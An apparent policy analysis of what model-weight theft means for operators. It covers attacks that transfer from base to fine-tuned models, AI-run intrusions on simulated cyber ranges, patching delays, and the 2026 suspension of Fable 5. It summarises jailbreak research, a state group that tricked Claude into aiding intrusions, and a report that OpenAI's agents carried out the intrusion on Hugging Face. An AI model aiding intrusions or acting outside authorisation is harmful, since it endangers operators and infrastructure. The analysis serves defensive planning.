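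Finally, the fraud works only if the bank acts on the model's wrong answer. If the model's approval releases the money immediately, the thief gets paid. If a person approves large payments, or the bank waits a day before sending them, it has another chance to stop the fraud.

Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice reaches the model 90% of the time, passes the other filters 50% of the time and leads to a payment 50% of the time. If the thief copied the bank's own version of the model, the invoice might mislead it in 50% of attempts, and the attack would succeed in about 11% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the thief had only the base model the bank started from, the invoice might mislead the bank's version in 20% of attempts, and the attack would succeed in 4.5%.

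The better copy makes a single attempt two and a half times as likely to work. This advantage shrinks over repeated attempts. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 91% with the better copy and 60% with the other. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, because a rule that stops one forged invoice will probably stop similar ones. The exact weights are most valuable against an operator that notices a failed attempt and reacts, because its attackers get few tries.

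### Fine-tuned versions and successors

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how often an attack on a base model also works on a retrained version. They took eight open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights and made five fine-tuned versions of each, giving each version some further training for a particular task. They then looked for prompts that would make the fine-tuned versions answer harmful requests.

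The paper's own method, which used the base model's weights, succeeded between 63% and 89% of the time on average, depending on the base model. Methods without those weights succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time. Several older methods did poorly even with the weights.

The results also show that a thief with the wrong version has less success. Averaged over the eight models, one standard search method succeeded about 50% of the time when it used the fine-tuned version's own weights and about 22% when it used only the base weights. Extra training on human feedback made the fine-tuned versions somewhat harder to attack, while compressing them to run on cheaper hardware made little difference.

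*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found a similar drop. Text attacks worked 55.8% of the time on average against a released model called Laya, and 31.2% and 21.6% of the time against two fine-tuned versions. Strings that worked on one version tended to work on the other, so an operator that fine-tunes a public model remains exposed to people who study the original. Attacks worked only 2.7% of the time against another version, which was trained on examples of such attacks. Even when some kinds of attack were left out of its training, the rate was 3.6%, compared with 36.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned version.

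Fine-tuning a model for protection may help much more than fine-tuning it for a task. *Snare* (2026) reports that attack strings developed on base models stopped working on versions with its protective fine-tuning. But *Snare*'s results concern its own defence, and NIST notes that researchers in this field have often published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with two defences against instructions hidden in documents. Earlier tests had found almost no successful attacks, but Yang and colleagues raised the success rate to as much as 96% by using copies of the model saved partway through its defensive training. Ordinary attackers don't have these copies, but a thief who got into a developer's storage might well find them beside the finished weights. They also found that attack strings developed on one model worked on another defended model that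 its developer had released separately.

Fine-tuned image models also inherit weaknesses from their base models. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made more than 20,000 comparisons and found that attackers with only the base weights could attack fine-tuned versions almost as well as attackers with full access to them. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), images designed to mislead one self-driving model also misled a model with a partly different design, including after further training.

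Attacks seem to carry over far less to new generations of a model. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, developed a set of attacks on each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models and tried each set on the other three. The transferred attacks produced harmful answers in 1.4% to 7.9% of cases, compared with 12% to 34% on the generation they were developed for. They got past refusals more often than that, but most of the resulting answers were harmless.

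Mitra found the attacks by sending requests, without using the weights. The work studied only one model family, whose generations differ in size and design. A minor update that keeps most of the old weights may behave more like a fine-tuned version than a new generation. An operator should therefore ask how much of the model its provider has changed before assuming that an upgrade protects it from a thief with the old weights.

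### Cylance, NeuralHash and F5

No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, but outsiders have studied other widely used products offline. Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to detect malicious files. The software ran on customers' computers, so the Australian company Skylight Cyber could reverse-engineer it without stealing anything.

According to Skylight's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the model was strongly biased towards a certain video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files, Cylance's software missed all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had caused the bias by putting some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

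CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, judged that finding a bypass took little effort. It put the success rate at about 85%, or 50% in Cylance's own tests. When BlackBerry agreed to buy Cylance in 2018, it said the company had more than 3,500 business customers. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing on 18 July 2019 without first telling Cylance, although Skylight withheld the name of the game. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal. Within days it corrected its cloud service and promised an update for customers' machines.

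Apple's NeuralHash is a closer parallel because outsiders obtained the weights of a neural network. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code for the comparison. Apple had already included the model in the iPhone's operating system, and on 18 August a developer published a way to extract it and run it on an ordinary computer. Within hours a researcher at Intel had made a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photo of a dog.

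More than a billion iPhones were in use, and many held the NeuralHash file, but Apple hadn't turned on the checks that used it, so the attack threatened no live system. Apple replied that the extracted model was not the final version, that its servers would check any match with a second, separate code, and that people would review the results. An attacker with a copy of NeuralHash could not have tested against the server check or the human review. Apple postponed the plan that September, after much wider criticism of its effect on privacy, and dropped it in December 2022.

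F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that directs and protects network traffic for many large companies and government agencies. In October 2025 it disclosed that state-backed hackers had spent a long time in its systems and had taken some of BIG-IP's source code, along with information about flaws F5 hadn't yet fixed. The stolen files also included details of how a small share of customers had set up their equipment. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted more than 266,000 BIG-IP devices reachable online.

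F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August and announced it on 15 October, together with fixes for 44 flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies a week to update the main products. F5 said at the time that it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws, so the case doesn't show how long it takes to get from a theft to a working attack. The thieves may not have used what they took, or victims may not have noticed.

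F5's engineers could find and correct each mistake in the code, but a model's provider has no comparable list of mistakes to fix. Nasr and colleagues note that more than a decade of research has not eliminated adversarial inputs. Blocking the ones a thief has already found would therefore leave others. The provider would have to change the model substantially, and every operator that relies on it would then have to test the new version.

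### What the weights reveal about data

A model memorises some of its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes similar attacks on face-recognition models, in which researchers reconstructed recognisable pictures of people in the training data.

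NIST uses the term "training data extraction" for the recovery of such text. It distinguishes this from membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal that the person had cancer.

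The evidence for membership inference against large language models is weak. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods on the original training data of open models and found that most did barely better than guessing. This is probably because such models are trained on billions of documents, most of them only about once. A small set of customer records is likely to leave a stronger trace, because a model may be trained on it several times during fine-tuning.

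A thief would learn nothing about the business of most customers of a hosted model from its base weights. The weights stay fixed after training, so they don't contain the patient notes that a hospital later sends to the model. Those notes could get into a later version only if the provider trained on them, and the large providers say they don't train on business customers' data by default. A thief might find the notes in the provider's logs, but taking them would be ordinary data theft.

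A customer's fine-tuned version is more revealing. The bank in the example trained its version on real transactions, some of which the model may have memorised. If the thief also has the base model, comparing the two would help to identify the memorised transactions, because text to which the bank's version assigns a much higher probability than the base model does probably came from the bank. The weights also contain what the model learned from the bank's training about suspicious payments. They give the thief an exact copy of the model the bank runs, and having an exact copy made attacks much more successful in the experiments on Magika and on Tan and colleagues' open models.

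A fine-tuned version can also be easier to steal. Companies often store fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes that works with the base model. An adapter may be less than a hundredth of the base model's size, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a leading model for weeks would hardly delay the theft of an adapter. The thief would still need the base model to use the adapter, but could download it if the company started from an open-weight model.

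### How much theft adds to attacks that already work

People can already get past a hosted model's safeguards without its weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier, which is few enough to hide in a busy customer's traffic.

An open-weight model can also serve as a free stand-in for a closed one. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on an open model transferred at high rates to closed models that the researchers could access only through public services. Tan and colleagues found that their attacks often worked more than 60% of the time even when developed on an unrelated base model.

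Criminals often use much simpler methods. NIST describes a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, used wigs to get past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that very few real attackers have used a model's internal calculations to do specific harm to a working system, because there is usually an easier way. Smith and Ingram add that many attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that an attacker already inside an operator's network will often find it more practical to tamper with the software around the model.

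Operators that run open-weight models are in effect already in the position that theft would create, since everyone has white-box access to the base model. If that access alone led to frequent and serious attacks, some should have come to light by now. Their absence is somewhat reassuring, but many of these deployments had little authority to move money or control equipment, and an operator that falls for a well-prepared document may never learn that someone tailored it to the model.

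Stealing a leading model that anyone can query would probably help attackers less than the term "white-box access" suggests. It would mainly help careful attackers who expect to be noticed. Anthropic caught several attackers by comparing requests over time, but that method would not reveal practice on a stolen copy. The same practice could also help against many operators that use the same version of the model, though each has its own instructions and filters.

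An attacker would gain more from stealing a model that outsiders cannot query. The bank's fraud model has no public chat window, so every live test means submitting a forged invoice that might alert the bank. With a copy of the model, an attacker could test thousands of forged invoices before submitting one to the bank.

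## A stolen model used to attack infrastructure

A thief can also use a stolen model to break into computer networks, including those of operators that have never used AI. For example, an attacker could use the model to get into a water company's office network and from there into the computers that control its pumps. The harm depends on how good the model is at hacking and how much its provider's safeguards had been limiting attackers.

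### Running a model without its provider

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and concluded that the attackers were a group backed by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group told the model it was doing defensive testing and split the work into harmless-looking tasks. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts, warned victims and brought in the authorities.

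If the group had stolen a copy of the model and removed its refusals, it would not have needed the pretence, and Anthropic would have had no logs to use to work out whom to warn. Losing those warnings is probably worse for operators than losing the refusals, because skilled attackers can often persuade a hosted model to help them anyway.

Jailbreaking a model is getting harder, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. These changes give some support to Anthropic's expectation that stricter safeguards will make stealing weights more attractive.

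### What the thief still needs

To run the model, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. A rough estimate is:

memory = N × b × 1.2

Here N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes per weight, and the factor of 1.2 leaves some room for the text the model is working on. The sizes below are assumptions. The estimate uses Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 gigabytes of memory and usually comes eight to a server, and a rent of $3 per chip per hour.

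| Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory | Chips, in full servers | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1.2 terabytes | 16 | about $35,000 |
| 2 trillion | 1 | 2.4 terabytes | 24 | about $52,000 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 6 terabytes | 48 | about $104,000 |
| 5 trillion, compressed | 0.5 | 3 terabytes | 24 | about $52,000 |

Two to six servers would therefore hold one working copy of the model, though running many attacks at once would take more. An amateur would struggle to pay for this, but a successful criminal gang could, and an intelligence service could easily afford it. A thief who rents the servers also risks being discovered by the cloud company, but a state with its own chips can avoid that risk.

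The thief needs skilled people too. Some have to write software that can run the model's particular design, as well as a scaffold, which is the program that lets the model issue commands and keep track of a long task. Others have to choose targets and check the model's work for errors. In the 2025 campaign, for example, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

State agencies are the attackers most likely to get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's defences, and they already employ good hackers. A stolen model would let the same staff run many more operations at once. For an agency with many foreign utilities to target, that extra capacity may be more useful than any new skill the model provides.

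Finally, the attacker needs a way into the target, such as a stolen password or a poorly maintained machine connected to the internet. Operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, is often on a separate network, and some of it has no outside connection. An attacker who reaches a controller still has to understand the plant to cause more than a brief stoppage.

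### What models have done in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

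The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. A newer version of a model can evidently be a better attacker even if its name stays the same, so the value of a theft depends on which version the thief steals.

| Range | Model | Results published | Runs completed |
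|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
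| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower, the institute's operational technology test, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the test that imitates office IT, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack three times. This is a small number of runs on one simulated plant, but it shows that models can handle more than office computers.

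Zero Energy is much harder than the other two. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research computers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

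A more typical run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about 1,300 tokens a second, most of them probably text the model was rereading, so a thief could plausibly match that rate with a few servers. Renting servers for a two-trillion-weight model for a month would cost as much as 300 such runs at the provider's prices. Stealing a model for a handful of attacks therefore makes little financial sense, but it appeals to attackers because a provider wouldn't knowingly sell them those runs.

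### What a simulated range leaves out

No security staff watched any of these networks for intruders or responded to alarms, though Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines. On the earlier ranges, a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. A real attacker has to work more slowly to stay hidden, and may lose access within minutes of setting off an alert.

Hiding may also be one of the models' weaker skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation by a company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of its individual network-attack tasks but scored only 52% on evasion, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

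A fault in Zero Energy's setup made the test easier by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what a model can do after someone has got it inside. The range also had no cloud services or real users, and a Windows password-protection feature was turned off.

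AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. This makes the test more realistic for model theft, because a thief would be working without safeguards too. Commentators often list the missing safeguards among the reasons not to worry, and they are one when the user is an ordinary OpenAI customer.

Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Utilities and hospitals often run old equipment that nobody can patch, and Zero Energy had none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks. He cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely",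 that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could each improve them, and a state agency would have all three. But an agency that wants to disable a power grid at a time it chooses has to stay hidden inside it for months. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) estimates that AI able to automate months-long campaigns may be a matter of years away, if progress continues at its historical rate.

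Attackers are already using AI against industrial equipment, as far as anyone knows without having stolen a leading model. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, which run pumps, valves and switches. Adaptive Security, a company that sells protection, describes the activity as reconnaissance across US facilities. Reconnaissance is far from damage, but it suggests that attackers would use a better model if they could get one.

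### The head start over open-weight models

If open-weight models soon match the leading closed ones, theft may seem to add little, since the attacker could simply wait.

The wait for an open-weight model to match the frontier is fairly short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges, but long attacks are closer to what an infrastructure operator would face.

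Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. It measured general ability, so its figure doesn't contradict AISI's longer estimate for cyber-offence.

The thief's head start can be longer than the lag, because a thief may get the model before the public does:

head start = d + L − s

Here d is the time from the end of training to the model's release, L is the lag from that release until an open-weight model matches it, and s is the time from the end of training to the theft. Suppose a thief copies a model one month after training ends (s = 1), and the developer releases it one month later (d = 2). With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the thief has a head start of 5 to 8 months, less the time needed to get the model running. Someone who steals the same model six months after its release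 might gain nothing.

The objection is therefore strong for old models and for criminals who can wait, but weaker for the newest models. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model when AISI and its US counterpart tested it, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. It did not refuse to help with attacks, however. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, despite the current gap.

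A thief who stays inside a developer's systems can also keep the head start by taking each new model as it appears. Open-weight models would fall further behind if the companies that make them stopped publishing their best ones, or if providers blocked the distillation that may help those companies keep up.

Everyone learns of an open release on the same day, and agencies such as the NCSC can warn operators about what attackers can now do. After an undetected theft, operators would keep planning for weaker attackers. But an open release reaches far more people, including many who could never steal weights, so it may well be the greater danger for a small hospital that worries mainly about criminals.

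Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who doubt that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested, since GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Even if they are right, operators would not be much safer from theft, because a thief could get similar abilities from either of two companies.

### Whether operators can patch in time

AISI regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find flaws in their software before attackers have anything as good. But a flaw they find remains a risk until the supplier has written a fix and the operator has installed it.

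Installing fixes often takes weeks. Organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, according to Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches. The UK government has cut its time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix them within hours.

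Operators patch operational technology (OT) more slowly than IT. In 2017, Wang, Li and colleagues studied more than 100,000 industrial control devices visible on the internet and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw being announced. The study is old, but the main reason for the delay remains. Installing a patch can mean stopping a turbine or a treatment plant, so engineers wait for a planned shutdown.

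Suppose a defender needs 30 days to find and report a flaw, the supplier needs 60 days to fix it, and operators need 32 days to install the fix. The total is 122 days, or about four months, which just fits within AISI's shortest lag. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year would wait half a year on average to install the fix, which brings the total to about nine months. By then, open-weight models would probably have caught up.

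If someone steals the model on the day of its release, the thief and the defenders start searching for flaws at the same time, so the defenders lose their four months of preparation. They also have to find and fix as many flaws as they can, because the thief needs only one that works. The defenders' advantage is that many companies can search at once and share what they find.

### The NSA tools leaked in 2017

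Criminals and governments have already used powerful attack tools stolen from their maker. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a fix on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

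WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak. It encrypted files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. The US and UK governments later blamed North Korea.

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It also infected 595 general practices. The NHS recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000, and in five areas some emergency patients had to travel further. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computers. Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for regular support, although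 NHS Digital had told trusts in March and April to install the fix.

Partly by luck, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, limited the damage on the first day when he registered a web address he found in WannaCry's code. The program stopped spreading from any machine that could reach that address.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the fix. It began in an update to Ukrainian tax software and spread through company networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. The passwords let it infect even machines that had the fix. The US and UK governments attributed it to the Russian military. It cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million, FedEx about $400 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

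In both cases, one government did harm with a tool that another had developed, and much of the harm fell on organisations that had no part in the dispute. Stolen weights could spread the same way if the thief sold or published them. They would not spread quite as easily as EternalBlue, a small program that ran on almost any computer, because a leading model needs servers and people who know how to use it.

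In 2017, defenders could block EternalBlue with a single patch because it depended on a particular flaw. A patch could not remove a stolen model's ability to find more flaws, so operators would have to fix each one as it became known, for as long as the model remained better than their defences.

### Why defenders can face more restrictions than the thief

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The company wanted a model to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. A model has to read the attacker's commands and malicious code to analyse an attack, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator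 from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that it says would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, inside the company. OpenAI reported in August that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion, so no thief was involved, but a stolen model would create the same imbalance. The thief would have a leading model with no filters, while a defender blocked by the filters would have to use an open-weight model that performed about as well as closed models released several months earlier.

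The company advises others to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That seems right, because removing the filters for everyone would also help attackers. A small water utility would probably have to rely on a security company to keep a model ready, because it could hardly provide the expensive servers and the staff to run them itself.

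Providers can exempt trusted defenders, as OpenAI does with vetted security professionals. A hospital cannot wait for vetting during an attack, so it has to apply beforehand, but many operators don't know they might need to.

Defenders have other constraints that no provider can remove. A thief's model can fail and try again, and the thief loses little if it crashes one of the target's servers. A grid operator that lets a model change settings on live equipment could cause the blackout it is trying to prevent, so people have to check the model's proposals first, while the attacker's model keeps working.

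### AI discoveries and encryption

A model can help an attacker by finding flaws in software. Finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption would also help, and could affect far more systems at once. Encryption keeps data private, and related mathematics supports digital signatures, which let a controller check that an update comes from its manufacturer.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned about some encryption systems already in use. It called the AI companies' discoveries and progress in quantum computing together a "significant threat", and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger methods faster. They should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

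The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the two statements are about different questions. He thinks well-implemented encryption is safe today, but that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

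Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, has a simple rule for deciding when this matters. An organisation has a problem if:

x + y > z

An organization is already late in changing its encryption if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time the change will take, is longer than the time until someone can break its present encryption. A hospital that must protect records for 30 years and needs five years to upgrade is late unless its present encryption will last 35 years. AI discoveries could shorten the time until that encryption is broken, and nobody outside the AI companies and the government knows by how much.

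Neither the AI companies nor the government has published what the companies found. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic announced a theoretical result about the newer encryption methods that organisations are supposed to be moving to. Some reports treated the warning as a response to that result, but a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The official would not say which companies were involved.

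A thief interested in encryption might steal a written account of the weakness instead of the model's weights. That file would be tiny, so limits on how much data can leave a developer's network would not stop the theft. A thief with only the weights would have to get the model to rediscover the weakness, which might take a great deal of computing and expert guidance. It would help to know that a weakness exists, which the NSA has now said publicly.

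## Losing the service when a model is withdrawn

A hospital can lose a service because of a model theft even if no one attacks the hospital itself. The provider may withdraw the stolen model, or a government may order it to, and every customer then loses the model at once. The decision to withdraw is hard because the provider cannot disable the thief's copy.

### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

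A server checks each password against its own record, so changing the record makes a stolen password useless within seconds. Anthropic could cut off the contractors who had reached Mythos Preview in much the same way. A stolen model runs on the thief's computer and never contacts the provider, so the provider cannot disable it this way.

A developer can prepare for theft by encrypting the model's weights and keeping the key in separate hardware, so that someone who copies only the encrypted file can't use it. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A thief who takes the decrypted weights, or both the encrypted file and the key, has a usable copy that nobody else can re-encrypt.

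The provider can make the thief's copy less useful for studying operators' systems by withdrawing the stolen model, because once operators stop running it, the copy no longer exactly matches any live system. But nothing the provider does will make the copy worse at breaking into computer networks.

### The provider's choices after a theft

Suppose a provider discovers that someone has copied a model that a bank uses to check invoices and a hospital uses to draft discharge letters. The provider might well keep serving the model while it investigates. Neither customer would lose service, but the thief could test forged invoices on a copy of the model the bank still uses. The hospital faces less risk because outsiders can rarely get text into its records and a doctor reads each letter. If the provider tells nobody, the bank won't know to check large payments more carefully.

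The provider could also add filters around the model. A thief who has only the weights can't test attacks against a new filter offline, but the filter may also block customers' harmless requests. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked one jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an operator's software may get some of its answers from a model it was never tested with.

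Retraining changes the weights themselves. If the provider trains the model only a little further, the thief's copy would probably still be useful, since attacks developed on base models often worked on fine-tuned versions in experiments by Tan and colleagues. A new generation of the model seems to offer better protection, but the provider needs months to train one and has to serve something in the meantime. Operators have to test their software again when the new model arrives.

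Moving customers to an existing model is much faster. The stolen weights immediately stop matching the model in use, unless the thief also took the other model's weights in the same intrusion. A provider that stores its models together may not be able to rule out that theft for some time. Operators get a model that may be less capable and may respond differently to their prompts.

Withdrawing the model without a substitute harms customers the most. Attacks rehearsed on the stolen copy no longer have a target, because no live system runs the model. But the thief can still use the copy to break into networks, including the hospital's, and the hospital's security team may have just lost access to the same model. Withdrawal is therefore a poor response to the theft of a model that is dangerous mainly because it is good at hacking, though it makes more sense for a model that approves payments.

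A provider can withdraw only the copies it hosts or controls. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, the provider can advise it to stop, but the operator decides whether to.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government, rather than the provider, decided to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June, and it received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

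The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

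Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* says the company had "mere hours", and a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *На уряд США подали до суду через заборону Claude Fable 5* (2026), says it had 90 minutes. By any of these accounts, no customer had time to test a replacement.

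The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem, because a hospital or utility in Ohio may employ engineers from India or Canada.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that all of those it tried could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied across the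 industry, essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's other models all stayed available. According to Anthropic's instructions to developers, as described by the Estonian news site am.ee (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. People chatting with Claude could therefore continue almost at once. Requests that other companies' software sent to Fable 5 failed until someone changed the software to use another model, so operators that had built Fable 5 into a service needed a programmer on a Friday night.

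Anthropic restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure". There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were promised only that it would return as quickly as possible.

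### Who lost access

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency belongs to the government that issued the order. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the agency had used the model to test the security of its internal networks. The testing teams had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, and lost it along with everyone else. One of the article's two anonymous sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under other arrangements.

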